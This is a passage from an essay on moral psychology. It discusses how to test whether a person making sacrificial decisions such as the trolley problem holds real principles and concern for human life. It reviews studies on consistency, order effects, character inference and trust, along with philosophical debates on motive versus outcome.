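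The formula also ignores the direction of a preference, because it squares the ratings. Someone who swapped Grace's ratings of the good and poor arguments would also score 94%. A person who always asked whether the doctor would get caught could look highly competent, unless the tester checked which arguments the person preferred. The formula ignores the strength of a preference too, so someone who hardly cares about any of the arguments can get a perfect score with ratings of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Lind ranked the arguments by Kohlberg's stages, so Gilligan's objection to those stages could apply to his test as well.

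A high Lind score may not be good evidence of concern either. Faiciuc (2023) compared several measures of moral reasoning, including Lind's, with measures of impartial benevolence. The one most closely related to benevolence was how much people preferred the highest level of argument on a different questionnaire. She thinks larger and more varied samples are needed, but the result suggests that the content of the arguments someone prefers may be better evidence of concern than how evenly they judge the two sides.

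### Tyrone Payton and Chip Ellsworth III

Another way to test for principle is to change something the person considers irrelevant and see whether the answer changes. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. Of these, 87% said race should not count. Only 38% said the same about age, so changing the victim's age would have been a poor test.

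In the first experiment, 88 students read a version of Footbridge in which throwing a large man in front of a trolley would save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story never mentioned race, but the researchers expected students to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white.

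The students then said whether the sacrifice was justified and moral, and whether they agreed with general statements, such as the claim that we should never kill innocent people even if the net result is better. Politically liberal students accepted the sacrifice more readily when the victim was Chip, while the more conservative students showed practically no difference. The liberals were therefore adjusting their support for what looked like general principles according to who the victim was.

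This experiment changed the race of the people saved as well as the victim's. The second, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the victim's name. In its scenario, throwing a badly injured man off a crowded lifeboat would keep it from sinking, and he would not survive either way. Liberals again accepted the sacrifice more readily when he was named Chip. Most of the participants from the public were also asked whether their answers would have changed if the victim had been of a different race, and 92% of them said no.

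Conservatives showed a bias of their own in a study of 144 students early in the Iraq War. They were more accepting of an attack that killed innocent civilians when Americans killed Iraqis than when Iraqis killed Americans. Liberals made no reliable distinction between the two cases.

The most important result for anyone designing a test came from a smaller study, in which 38 students answered both trolley stories, one after the other. All of them wrote that race should not matter. Their two sets of answers correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 gave identical ratings both times. But liberals who saw the name Tyrone first were less accepting of sacrifice in both stories than liberals who saw Chip first.

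An examiner who gave one person both versions would find nearly perfect consistency and could easily miss the bias. The students noticed that the cases were alike and matched their second answer to their first. Giving each version to a different group reveals the bias, but doesn't show which members of a group were biased. An examiner might instead give one person both versions, separated by several weeks and many other questions, in the hope that the person forgets the first.

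The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of the main results only just reached statistical significance, in fairly small samples, so the experiments are worth repeating with many more people.

Someone can fail this test and still be concerned for human life. Uhlmann and colleagues think the liberals were probably reacting against racial prejudice. A student who couldn't approve of throwing Tyrone off a bridge may have been thinking about how often Black people have been treated as expendable. She agreed that race should not count, so she was inconsistent by her own standard, but her motive was better than that of many consistent people. Huck Finn also treated Jim better than his own principles allowed.

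The test also needs a judgement about which cases are alike. Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out that people we call hypocrites may not have contradicted themselves, because they may see a difference between two cases that we see as the same. Uhlmann and colleagues dealt with this by asking people directly whether race should matter. A tester who skips that step may penalize people for disagreeing with the tester about which cases are alike.

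### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Students might lack settled principles because they have never had to work them out, but that explanation is less plausible for professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The dilemmas included Switch and Push, their version of Footbridge. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

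If Switch and Push are morally equivalent, they are equivalent whichever comes first. Schwitzgebel (2011) reported how many people gave both acts the same rating:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |

People tend to condemn Push whether they see it before or after Switch. They often approve of Switch when they see it first, but tend to condemn it after condemning Push.

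The order of the dilemmas also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. After the dilemmas, participants said whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect implies. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers agreed if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas favored the same answer as the first, the figures were 70% and 28%. He concluded that in cases like these, philosophers often use their skill to find principles that justify a verdict they have already reached.

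Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer as the others, but the order of the cases influenced their answers just as much. The order also influenced philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem, and those who said they had held a stable opinion about it before the study.

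The philosophers were no better at ignoring the wording of a question. In choices about a disease or a nuclear accident, participants could accept a certain number of deaths or gamble on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose to gamble when the options gave the number who would die, but 32% did when the options described the same outcomes as lives saved.

But this time the order of the trolley cases made little difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing Push or a similar case first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had too few participants in the conditions closest to the original study to say whether the earlier result was a fluke. It is therefore fairly well established that order affects philosophers' verdicts, but much less certain that it affects which principles they endorse.

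Some critics object that an order effect may reflect learning. Considering Push might help people notice something about Switch that they would otherwise overlook, such as that the man on the side track has not agreed to die. Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that experts are unlikely to have learned anything during a short questionnaire that would justify changing their minds. This reply is convincing for people who have taught the trolley problem for years, but less so for everyone else.

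Even if the order effect is entirely a bias, it doesn't show that philosophers have no principles. In the first study, order changed the share who rated the two acts the same by 19 percentage points. That is a worrying number of experts, but many others might have given the same answers in any order. As with the name swap, a tester who sees a philosopher's answers in only one order can't tell whether a different order would have changed them.

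### Principles that people cannot state

Suppose Ben refuses to push the man in Footbridge and, when an interviewer asks why, can only say that it would be wrong. He will do badly on Kohlberg's test, but he may still be following a principle.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied three principles that guide people's judgements:

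- harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act;
- harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect;
- harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

Cushman and colleagues had participants justify their judgements. The participants generally mentioned the first and third principles but not the second. They had judged intended harm more harshly without being able to say that they were doing so. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that some of these patterns appear in early childhood, long before children could explain the doctrine of double effect.

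The second principle may have only a weak influence, though. Feltz and May (2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants and found that people judge harm used as a means only slightly differently from harm as a side effect. Some earlier studies found no difference, especially when the harm did not involve physical contact. Some people who seem to be following an unstated principle about intention may instead be reacting to the thought of physical contact with the victim.

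People commonly follow rules they cannot state. Most English speakers would say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few could give the rule. If we count Ben as unprincipled because his verdict came before his principle, we may have to say the same of Foot and Thomson.

Schwitzgebel suspects philosophers of doing something that looks very similar from the outside, because they too reach a verdict and then find a principle to fit it. One way to tell the difference is to try new cases. If Ben has been following a principle about using people as means, he should also refuse to let the surgeon cut up the healthy visitor, and object less to a death that is only a side effect. He should give the same answers next month if the cases come in a different order and with different names. If he made up the principle to defend one verdict, it will probably fail to predict his verdicts on the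 new cases.

This kind of testing does not depend on how well people explain their reasoning, which is a great advantage over Kohlberg's interview. But it takes many cases, and more than one principle usually fits the answers. If every case of pushing also involves intending the death, the tester cannot tell whether Ben objects to intending deaths or to pushing people. To separate the two, Cushman and colleagues had to compare dilemmas that differed in only one of these respects.

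### When the principle is cruel

Suppose a hospital official always sacrifices the poorest patient when someone has to die. She can explain that wealthy patients pay for the hospital. Her answer stays the same whether a patient is called Tyrone or Chip, whatever order the cases come in, and from one month to the next. She also points out bad arguments for her own policy. Himmler might have done well on some of the consistency tests described so far, and this official could pass all of them.

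Carl would also give the same answer after the name swap, because he doesn't care who is on the side track. Changing the name changes the answers of people who feel something about the victim, so a person can be consistent because they feel nothing about any of the victims.

The obvious remedy, as with Himmler, is to give no credit for bad principles. Kohlberg did this to some extent, because his highest stages require respect for everyone's rights, and the official's policy would probably not meet that requirement. But Gilligan and Emler objected that his scoring took sides on moral questions. The name swap has the same problem with a racist who openly thinks that race should matter. His answers change with the victim's race, as his principle requires, so the tester can fail him only by judging the principle wrong.

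The British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a more neutral test. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that people who apply a moral principle to others must be willing to accept it if they were in the other person's place. He thought most people with cruel principles would give them up if they honestly imagined this. The hospital official might reconsider if she pictured herself as the poorest patient on the ward.

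Hare admitted that the test would not work on everyone. He described a fanatical Nazi who sincerely says that if he turned out to be Jewish, he should be killed too. This man applies his principle consistently, even to himself. Hare thought that such people were rare. A tester who judged only consistency could not mark the Nazi down, though his willingness to die for his principle does not help the people he would kill.

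## What observers take as signs that a decider cares

Almost everyone would distrust Hare's Nazi without needing a consistency test. People judge each other's character every day without questionnaires, and psychologists have studied which details of a decision they rely on. If ordinary observers are good at recognising concern for human life, an examiner could copy their methods or ask several of them to judge the decider.

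### Reading character from acts

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier's *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015) argues that people who seem to be judging an act are often judging the person who did it. We need to know whom to trust, so we treat what people do as evidence of what they are like. This person-centred account owes a lot to Hume.

If the account is correct, a small offence can affect observers' judgment of a person's character more than a serious one. In one experiment, participants who imagined hiring an executive preferred a candidate who would be paid an extra $1 million in salary to one who had asked for a $40,000 marble table, because they took the request as a sign of poor integrity. In another, participants thought it was worse for a man to beat up his girlfriend than her cat, but they thought the man who beat the cat was more coldhearted and sadistic.

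Observers also care about a person's motives when he had no real choice. In a third study, participants read about hijackers who forced an airline passenger to kill another hostage. They held the passenger more responsible if he had wanted to kill the man anyway. They would presumably also hold Foot's tram driver more responsible if he had a grudge against the man on the side track.

According to Uhlmann and colleagues, observers learn more about a decider from an act when it is rare and when few motives could explain it. They learn less from a donation to charity than from a theft, because a donation may come from kindness or from a wish to impress people. Observers also learn more from decisions that are quick and easy, that come with genuine emotion, or that require the decider to give something up.

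### Quick and slow decisions

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly, and Nate decided only after long and careful deliberation. Participants who read that both men handed in the wallets thought Justin had the better character, while those who read that both men kept the money thought he had the worse.

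Critcher and colleagues compare a decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives that ends quickly if one side is much stronger. To test this, they told 553 students about Pamela, a struggling mother whose wealthy employer took a suspicious interest in her son. He offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt the boy, and Pamela took either three seconds or three days to answer. The students rated on seven-point scales how much she wanted to protect her children and how much she wanted money.

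| Pamela's answer | Stronger motive, after three seconds | Stronger motive, after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the offer | Protecting her children, by 3.9 points | Protecting her children, by 2.8 points |
| Accepted the offer | Money, by 3.3 points | Money, by 1.7 points |

Students thought worse of Pamela if she accepted quickly. They thought slightly better of her if she refused quickly, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

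In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, however, people judged a hospital director more harshly the longer he deliberated over whether to pay for a sick child's transplant or spend the money on equipment, whichever he chose. Critcher and colleagues repeated part of this study with 181 students, who all read that the director let the child die. These students judged him more harshly if he had decided quickly (an average of 4.15 on a nine-point scale) than if he had decided slowly (3.39). The quick director also found the decision easy and the slow one found it very difficult, so the students may have been responding to his struggle rather than the time he took.

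In all these stories, one option is clearly worse to most participants. Critcher and colleagues say in a note that their theory takes no position on true dilemmas, where it is unclear what is right. That is a large gap for anyone applying the theory to Switch. Participants had to know that keeping the wallet was wrong before they could count Justin's speed against him. If Ana pulls the lever at once, an observer who approves may think she was sure of her values, while one who disapproves may think she killed a man without stopping to think.

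### Distress, pleasure and warmth

Visible feelings also influence how people judge a decider. Critcher and colleagues describe a study in which a mother suggests that her child mow a neighbour's lawn. Participants praised the child less for helping grudgingly than for helping willingly. In another study, a woman spilled coffee on her assistant's trousers. Participants judged her less harshly if she grimaced than if she smiled and nodded, because the smile suggested that she had meant to do it.

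Uhlmann and colleagues report a more extreme case. When there were signs that a murderer had enjoyed the killing, participants thought worse of him and were more likely to recommend the death penalty, but they did not think the killing itself was any more wrong. So they could judge the agent separately from the act. Observers who would doubt the lorry driver if he felt no agent-regret are making the same kind of judgement.

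In most trolley studies, though, observers don't see the decider's face. Rom, Weiss and Conway (2017), in *Judging those who judge*, propose that observers infer from the answer how much feeling and how much reasoning lay behind it, then use this to judge the decider's character. They tend to see someone who refuses to sacrifice the one person as warmer, and someone who accepts the sacrifice as more competent.

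This is a reasonable guess about why people choose as they do, but it can easily be wrong. Reynolds and Conway found that people who hate to see suffering feel more drawn to both options. Ana may have pulled the lever because she could not bear to watch five people die, but an observer who knows only her choice may think she simply compared the number of deaths.

### Right acts by people who seem bad

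A decider is less likely to have selfish motives if the choice leaves them worse off. Kant's shopkeeper, whose honesty was good for business, would have seemed more sincere if it had lost him money. In many sacrificial dilemmas, however, the decider benefits from the sacrifice, and observers notice this.

Uhlmann and colleagues describe experiments by Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013), in which participants read about passengers on a sinking lifeboat who threw an injured man overboard to save the rest. Participants thought this was morally right, but they also thought the passengers might have acted to save themselves, and judged the passengers' characters deficient.

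Self-interest cannot explain the results of the other experiments, which described a hospital administrator much like Tetlock's. He bought equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for one little boy's operation. Participants said he had acted on principle and made a praiseworthy decision, but they thought he had a worse character, largely because he seemed to lack empathy.

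These findings are partly encouraging for anyone who wants to judge the decider, because they show that ordinary people already distinguish a right act from a good agent and consider motives when they evaluate the agent. But participants inferred that the administrator lacked empathy from the choice they had just called praiseworthy. He might have lain awake thinking about the boy, or about the future patients, whom nobody in the story had met. An examiner who relied on these participants would mark him down for making the decision they considered right.

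Participants also rated this administrator as a better leader than one who saved the boy. Conway had asked who we would want in charge of an overwhelmed hospital, and it may be someone we would not choose as a friend. "Trustworthy" can mean that a person will be kind to us or will make hard decisions well, and observers seem to look for different signs of each.

### Trusting people who refuse

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Everett, Pizarro and Crockett measured trust with money. They told American online workers how other workers had answered Footbridge, with a short reason for each answer. The person who would push said it is better to save five lives than one, and the person who would not push said killing is just wrong, even if it has good consequences.

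Participants then played a trust game, in which the participant can send any amount of their money to the other person. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the other person decides how much to return. Sending everything can pay well, but only if the other person shares the proceeds.

In a version with real money, 144 participants each played with either someone who refused to push or someone who would push. Those paired with someone who refused sent 59% of their money, compared with 40% for those paired with someone who would push. The first group also expected a larger share back, 28% compared with 21%. When asked which partner they would prefer, 74% chose the one who refused.

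Everett and colleagues then changed the dilemma. In Trapdoor, flipping a switch drops the large man onto the track, so nobody has to push him. In another story, a soldier's leg is caught in a trap, and approaching enemy troops will torture him to death unless his leader kills him first. The table shows the results of four of the studies.

| Dilemma | Participants who would refuse | Money sent to a person who refused | Money sent to a person who accepted the killing | Participants who preferred the person who refused |
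|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 72% | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| Trapdoor | 61% | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| Switch | 27% | 53% | 59% | No reliable preference |
| Trapped soldier | 25% | 51% | 64% | 41% |

The gap was smaller in Trapdoor than in Footbridge, and there was no reliable difference in Switch. In the soldier's case it reversed, and participants entrusted more money to the person who would kill him. A larger study of 740 people compared Footbridge and Switch directly. Participants again entrusted more money to people who refused to push than to people who would push, but there was no reliable difference in Switch. They still rated the person who refused in Switch as slightly more moral, though that gap was about a sixth as large as in Footbridge.

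Everett and colleagues think that participants were looking for respect for persons. Pushing the large man uses his body as a tool, while turning the trolley in Switch does not use anyone. The soldier seems to want to be killed, since he begs his leader not to leave him to be tortured. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks whether people like those who follow rules or those who seem trustworthy. The soldier's case suggests that following rules is not enough to earn trust, because participants sent less money to the person who followed the rule against killing.

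The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that people trust those who agree with them. Wherever participants clearly preferred one partner, that partner had given the same answer as most of them. But agreement alone cannot explain why the minority who would push in Footbridge did not generally prefer others who would push. In one study, this minority expected the person who refused to push to return more money. Everett and colleagues suggest that these participants liked both people who agreed with them and people who refuse to push, and that the two preferences cancelled out.

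The result has been replicated at least once, by Bostyn and Roets (2017) in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their attempt as successful in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, describe findings that support the person-centred account as highly replicable, but Uhlmann helped develop that account.

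Most participants in these experiments were American students or online workers judging strangers about whom they knew almost nothing. *The moral psychology of raceless genderless strangers* warns that such judgements may not carry over to real life, where people also respond to race, gender, age and religion. For example, students judged Tyrone and Chip differently, which shows how much a name can affect these judgements.

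### Observers cannot set the choice aside

The people in these studies treated refusing to push as evidence of good character, so they judged someone who would push less favorably from the start. The argument for judging the decider, by contrast, requires an examiner to look past the choice to the concern behind it.

Other signs did not remove that disadvantage. In one study, Everett and colleagues told 292 people that someone had found the Footbridge decision either very easy or very difficult. Participants judged a person who would push to be more moral if that person had found the decision difficult, perhaps because the difficulty suggested reluctance to kill. But they did not send that person reliably more money. Difficulty did not improve the reputation of a person who refused. If anything, that person looked slightly better after finding the decision easy. So observers may want Ana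 to be torn and Ben to be certain, even if both care equally about all six people.

The reasons people gave for their verdicts also had surprisingly little effect. In a second version of the soldier's story, with 454 participants, he asks his leader either to kill him or to spare him. Participants thought better of people whose verdict matched his wishes, and sent them more money. As long as the verdict matched, talking about respecting the soldier's wishes, reducing suffering or never killing made no reliable difference. One sentence of explanation may be too little to judge anyone by, but the result should worry an examiner who hopes to reward good reasons, because these participants mostly rewarded people for agreeing with the soldier.

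Opinions about a person can also change what observers believe about the facts. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a study in which participants remembered a restaurant customer's unpaid bill as larger if he had left without paying on purpose than if he had forgotten to pay. In another study, participants were more likely to blame a driver for causing a complicated accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present. Uhlmann and colleagues don't think such judgements are always irrational, since character can be useful evidence when the facts are unclear. But an examiner who dislikes a choice may reason in a circle, taking the choice as a sign of callousness and then judging it more harshly because the decider seems callous.

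As a precaution, the examiner could hide the choice from the people who rate concern. They could read what Ana asked before deciding, or watch how she treated the dead man's family, without learning whether she had pulled the lever. This would not work for statements that reveal the choice, such as "I couldn't let five people die." It would also remove some real evidence of concern, particularly in easy cases such as the one with an empty side track. But the examiner could reveal the choice later and see how much the rating changed.

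### How accurate are these judgements?

Everett and colleagues measured how trustworthy people seemed, and say it is still unknown whether people who refuse are more trustworthy. They suggest that these people might be, because a dishonest person who claims to follow strict rules runs a greater risk of being exposed as a hypocrite, which makes such claims safer for honest people. This could hold in a village, where neighbours would notice if someone broke the rules, but it applies much less to an online questionnaire. The known links between choice and character are also weak.

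Cruelty to a cat may be a more reliable sign of character than a choice in Footbridge, because people are rarely cruel to cats by accident or on principle, while people who care about human life often disagree about Footbridge. Uhlmann and colleagues cite evidence that cruelty to animals predicts low empathy and later antisocial behaviour, so participants may have been right to think so badly of the man who beat the cat.

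In seven studies reported in *The strategic moral self*, Rom and Conway found that participants correctly predicted how their answers to dilemmas would affect other people's views of their warmth and competence. When a situation favoured one of these traits, participants changed their public answers to display it, but not their private ones. A job candidate might therefore refuse to push the man when interviewing at a hospice, but say they would push him when interviewing for a job managing disaster relief.

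People can fake distress too. Suppose 1,000 people have just pulled the lever in Switch, and 900 of them care about the man they killed while 100 do not. If 60% of the caring people weep and 10% of the indifferent ones do, then 550 people weep, of whom only 10, or about 2%, are indifferent. Tears are therefore good evidence of concern in this group. The absence of tears is much weaker evidence of indifference, since 360 of the 450 people who do not weep care about the man.

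If the indifferent people learn that observers look for tears and start weeping as often as everyone else, 60 of the 600 people in tears will be indifferent. That is 10%, the same as in the whole group, so the observer learns nothing from the tears. A sign of concern is useful only while caring people show it more often than indifferent people do, and rewarding the sign gives indifferent people a reason to copy it.

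Training can make people who care look indifferent. Surgeons and ambulance crews learn to stay calm because their patients would be worse off if they didn't. An observer who expects tears from everyone could mistake an experienced paramedic for someone like Carl. Colleagues who have seen her check on patients after her shift could judge better.

Speed is just as ambiguous a sign of caring. Critcher and colleagues point out that someone may decide quickly because they have not understood the decision, or because the wrong option doesn't tempt them. Someone else may be slow because they have never thought about the issue. People who have thought hard about a moral question may forget that others need time to do so, and be unfairly suspicious of them. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for 20 years could answer in three seconds, but we couldn't tell from that whether she cares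 more than a student who takes an hour.

Critcher and colleagues did not study decisions that people have to make quickly. They suggest that observers might excuse a bad choice made under pressure, or might treat it as especially revealing because the person had no time to hide anything. In Switch, a bystander who deliberates for too long lets the five die, whatever she eventually decides. Someone who cares about them may therefore rush to the lever, and an observer on the footbridge would find it hard to tell her apart from Carl.

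Even well-informed observers may not be judging how much a decider cares about human life in general. Crockett, Everett and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how people form impressions of character and concluded that people roughly follow Bayesian principles, revising their opinions according to the strength of new evidence. But people depart from these principles in ways that may help them maintain relationships, and they look for features of a decision that show whether someone would make a good partner or friend. People usually want friends who would never push them off a bridge, and that preference gives no weight to the five strangers on the track.

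## Objections to judging motive over outcome

If the five people on the track in Switch could choose who stands at the lever, they would choose Carl, who saves them without caring about them, over Ben, who cares about them but lets them die. The man on the side track would prefer Dora to Ana for a similar reason. People whose lives depend on a decision have good reason to ask why anyone would judge the decider by anything other than the outcome.

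### Can a bad motive make a rescue wrong?

Most moral philosophers think an act can be right whatever the motive behind it. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid.

Mill held that a motive makes no difference to the morality of an act unless it changes the act itself, though it matters to our opinion of the agent, especially if it reveals a lasting disposition. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out in order to torture him, and Davies doubted that this rescue should be called morally right. Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant intends a rescue followed by torture, so pulling the man out is the first step of an atrocity and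 a different act from an ordinary rescue.

This distinction is harder to draw than Mill suggests. The rescuer who hopes for a reward also has a further plan, and someone could call his rescue the first step of a business transaction. The tyrant's case seems different mainly because his plan will harm the man in the water.

The philosopher Ramon Das (2003) described a man who dives into a swimming pool to save the young child of a woman he is dating. He cares nothing for the child and only wants to impress the mother so that she will sleep with him. In *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)*, Renz (2020) agrees with most people that the man does the right thing for deplorable reasons.

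Michael Slote's theory has trouble allowing that someone can do the right thing from a bad motive. Van Zyl's *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics* attributes to Slote the view that an act is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive, or at least does not express a vicious one. Slote applied this view to an example from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in which a prosecutor does his duty by trying to convict a defendant but acts out of malice. Slote says that the prosecutor acts wrongly, but also that he has a duty to prosecute. If the prosecutor dropped the case out of horror at his own malice, he would probably be showing too little concern for his job, and that would be wrong too.

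Michael Brady found a paradox in judging acts by their motives. Suppose a prosecutor has a duty to prosecute because refusing would express a bad motive. If he would prosecute out of malice, prosecuting would also express a bad motive, so by the same reasoning he also has a duty not to prosecute.

Das's rescuer faces a similar problem. Slote says that malicious people can at least refrain from acting on their malice. But the rescuer has no other reason to dive in, so he can do that only by letting the child drown, as Fink points out in *Acting with Good Intentions*. The rescuer also cannot simply choose to care about the child. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that people cannot produce a motive at a moment's notice, so they cannot have a duty to act from one here and now.

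A person can also act from mixed motives. Renz attributes this problem to Driver's *Monkeying with Motives* (1995) and illustrates it with a philanthropist who pays for a hospital partly out of benevolence and partly out of an unhealthy concern for his reputation. Either motive alone would have been enough for him to donate. The donation seems to be both right and wrong by Slote's criterion.

Daniel Doviak tried to repair the theory by scoring the virtues and vices that an act expresses. Each virtue gets a value between 0 and 1, and each vice a value between 0 and −1. The right act is the available one with the highest total. If the philanthropist's benevolence is worth 0.5 and his vanity −0.4, the donation scores 0.1, and it is right unless he could have done something that scored higher. Das's rescuer also acts rightly, because leaving the child to drown would add callousness to his other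 faults.

Renz accepts that this solves the problem of mixed motives, but not the problem of the rescuer. If the man could also have saved the child out of smug self-righteousness, a slightly better motive than his own, his actual rescue would no longer have the highest score. Doviak would then have to call it wrong, although the child is just as safe. Renz also imagines Larry, who loves stealing and is considering only whether to steal out of envy or boredom. Boredom scores higher, so it seems Larry ought to steal out of boredom. Doviak could reply that Larry is free not to steal, but the problem of the rescuer would remain.

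Van Zyl's own solution is to determine what someone ought to do by asking what a virtuous person would characteristically choose, and to assess what they did by their actual motive. The prosecutor ought to prosecute, because someone who cared about the job would, but he acts wrongly if he does it out of malice. This removes the contradiction, though it does not always give good advice. Kawall describes a bad-tempered squash player who has just lost a match. A virtuous player would shake the winner's hand, but if this player tried, she would punch her opponent in the face, so she ought to force a smile and leave instead.

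Van Zyl also concedes most of what Mill wanted, because under this solution the prosecutor's motive no longer affects what he ought to do. The objection therefore succeeds against using Ana's concern to decide whether she should pull the lever. It does not refute the argument for judging the decider, which is about what to think of Ana.

### Should the decider look inward?

A person who took Slote's theory as a guide might examine their own feelings when they should be attending to the people in danger. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a pool might wonder whether diving in would express kindness. Das (2015), in *Virtue Ethics and Right Action*, says that any plausible account of how to act must consider the external world, including foreseeable consequences. *Agent based Theories of Right Action* makes the related criticism that people ought to be able to use a moral theory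 permissibly when they deliberate, and that agent-based theories fail this requirement for many virtues concerned with other people.

Thomson made a similar argument about intentions in *Self-Defense* (1991). She imagined a pilot in a just war who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very strange to tell him that it depends on his intentions. On that advice, he could drop the bombs if he aimed to destroy the factory and merely foresaw the children's deaths, but not if he aimed to kill the children and terrorise the enemy, even though the same bombs would fall on the same buildings. Thomson thought he should decide by considering the factory, the hospital and the war, not his own intentions.

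In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon agreed that intention does not usually settle whether an act is permissible, and explained why it can seem to. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided. The pilot's intention matters for criticism because it shows what he counted as a reason, and therefore what his act means to the children's families. It also helps us predict what he will do next.

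Both were arguing against the doctrine of double effect, which Foot considered as an explanation of her cases. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

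A bystander who turns the trolley to save the five can meet all four conditions of the doctrine of double effect. Someone who pushes a man off the footbridge seems to fail the third, because the harm to the man is what stops the trolley. Suppose Foot's tram driver steers towards the one man because he hates him and wants him dead. He fails the second condition, so the doctrine forbids him to do what it permits another driver to do. The five men on the other track could reasonably object to dying because of their driver's grudge.

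Thomas Nagel defended the distinction behind the doctrine in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that people who aim at a harm let it guide what they do. For example, a pilot who wants to kill the children has a reason to change course if they run to a shelter, while a pilot who wants only to destroy the factory does not. Nagel thought this makes aiming at harm especially objectionable, because we should be trying to avoid evil, not adjusting our actions to make sure it happens.

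On this view, an intention is more like a plan than a private feeling. The driver with the grudge may steer away from the five, but he must do it in order to save them, and he must not speed up if the man on the side track starts to climb clear. Fink adds that people can choose their intentions but not their motives, so the driver could comply immediately while still hating the man.

Fink gives his own example of a doctor who withdraws life support from a dying patient. He thinks she acts compassionately if she intends to spare the patient suffering, but callously and therefore wrongly if she intends to save the hospital money. But if continuing the treatment would only prolong the patient's pain, the family would be unlikely to want it continued until a doctor with better intentions could stop it. Thomson's point still seems right about what should happen to the patient.

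Nagel gives an observer a good reason to care what the pilot is aiming at, but he does not fully answer Thomson, who could forbid the pilot to chase the children without forbidding the original raid. Even if Nagel is right, the doctrine gives only limited support to judging people by their concern, because it applies to intentions. Carl pulls the lever to make the trolley swerve and does not aim at anyone's death, and the doctrine was not designed to detect his indifference.

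A better reply to the complaint about looking inward is that the examiner can consider Ana's motive while Ana thinks about the people on the track. If she cares about them, she will be thinking about them anyway, like the husband in Williams's example who saves his wife without first considering whether morality permits it. This reply succeeds as long as Ana does not know about the examination. If she knows that someone will grade her concern, she may spend some of her few seconds thinking about how she will be judged.

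### Harm by people who care

The philosopher Adam Morton argues that well-meaning people do much of their harm through what he calls moral incompetence. In *Moral Incompetence*, he describes people who have good principles and admirable intentions but are bad at working out what to do.

Morton gives the example of Ruth, a professor who has to tell her student Sam that he has passed an oral examination. Most of the examiners think he is unsuited to research, and Ruth rightly believes that he should know. She tries to be kind but handles it badly. Sam had no idea, and he sinks into a depression and thinks about suicide until another professor gets him to the university health service. Morton supposes that such things keep happening to Ruth. She is too confident in her intentions to notice the results, so she does not think of first asking colleagues who know Sam better, or of starting with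 a long talk about his plans. Morton says she may be more of a menace than someone who is slightly unkind.

Teresa, another of Morton's characters, withdraws her application for a promotion out of sympathy for a colleague who badly wants it, although she may have children to support and no second chance. George tells each of two applicants for the same job that he will rank them first, and then can't find a decent way to resolve the conflict. Morton compares moral competence to riding a unicycle, because a person may have good balance and coordination but be unable to combine them. Ruth, Teresa and George could all do well on a test of concern and principle, which would miss their actual weakness.

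Fanatics can do great harm out of concern for others. Himmler seems to have let his principles overrule what sympathy he had, but an inquisitor who burns a heretic because he believes it will save a whole town from eternal torment may care deeply about the townspeople, and perhaps about the heretic.

One reply is that real concern includes trying to get things right. *Accidental Rightness* (van Zyl, 2009) quotes Slote as saying that we can doubt someone is really benevolent if she could find out about a defect in her own thinking but doesn't care enough to. By this standard, Ruth's concern is imperfect, because she could have noticed how her students looked when they left her office. An examiner could therefore look for evidence that deciders ask for advice, check what happened afterwards and change their habits.

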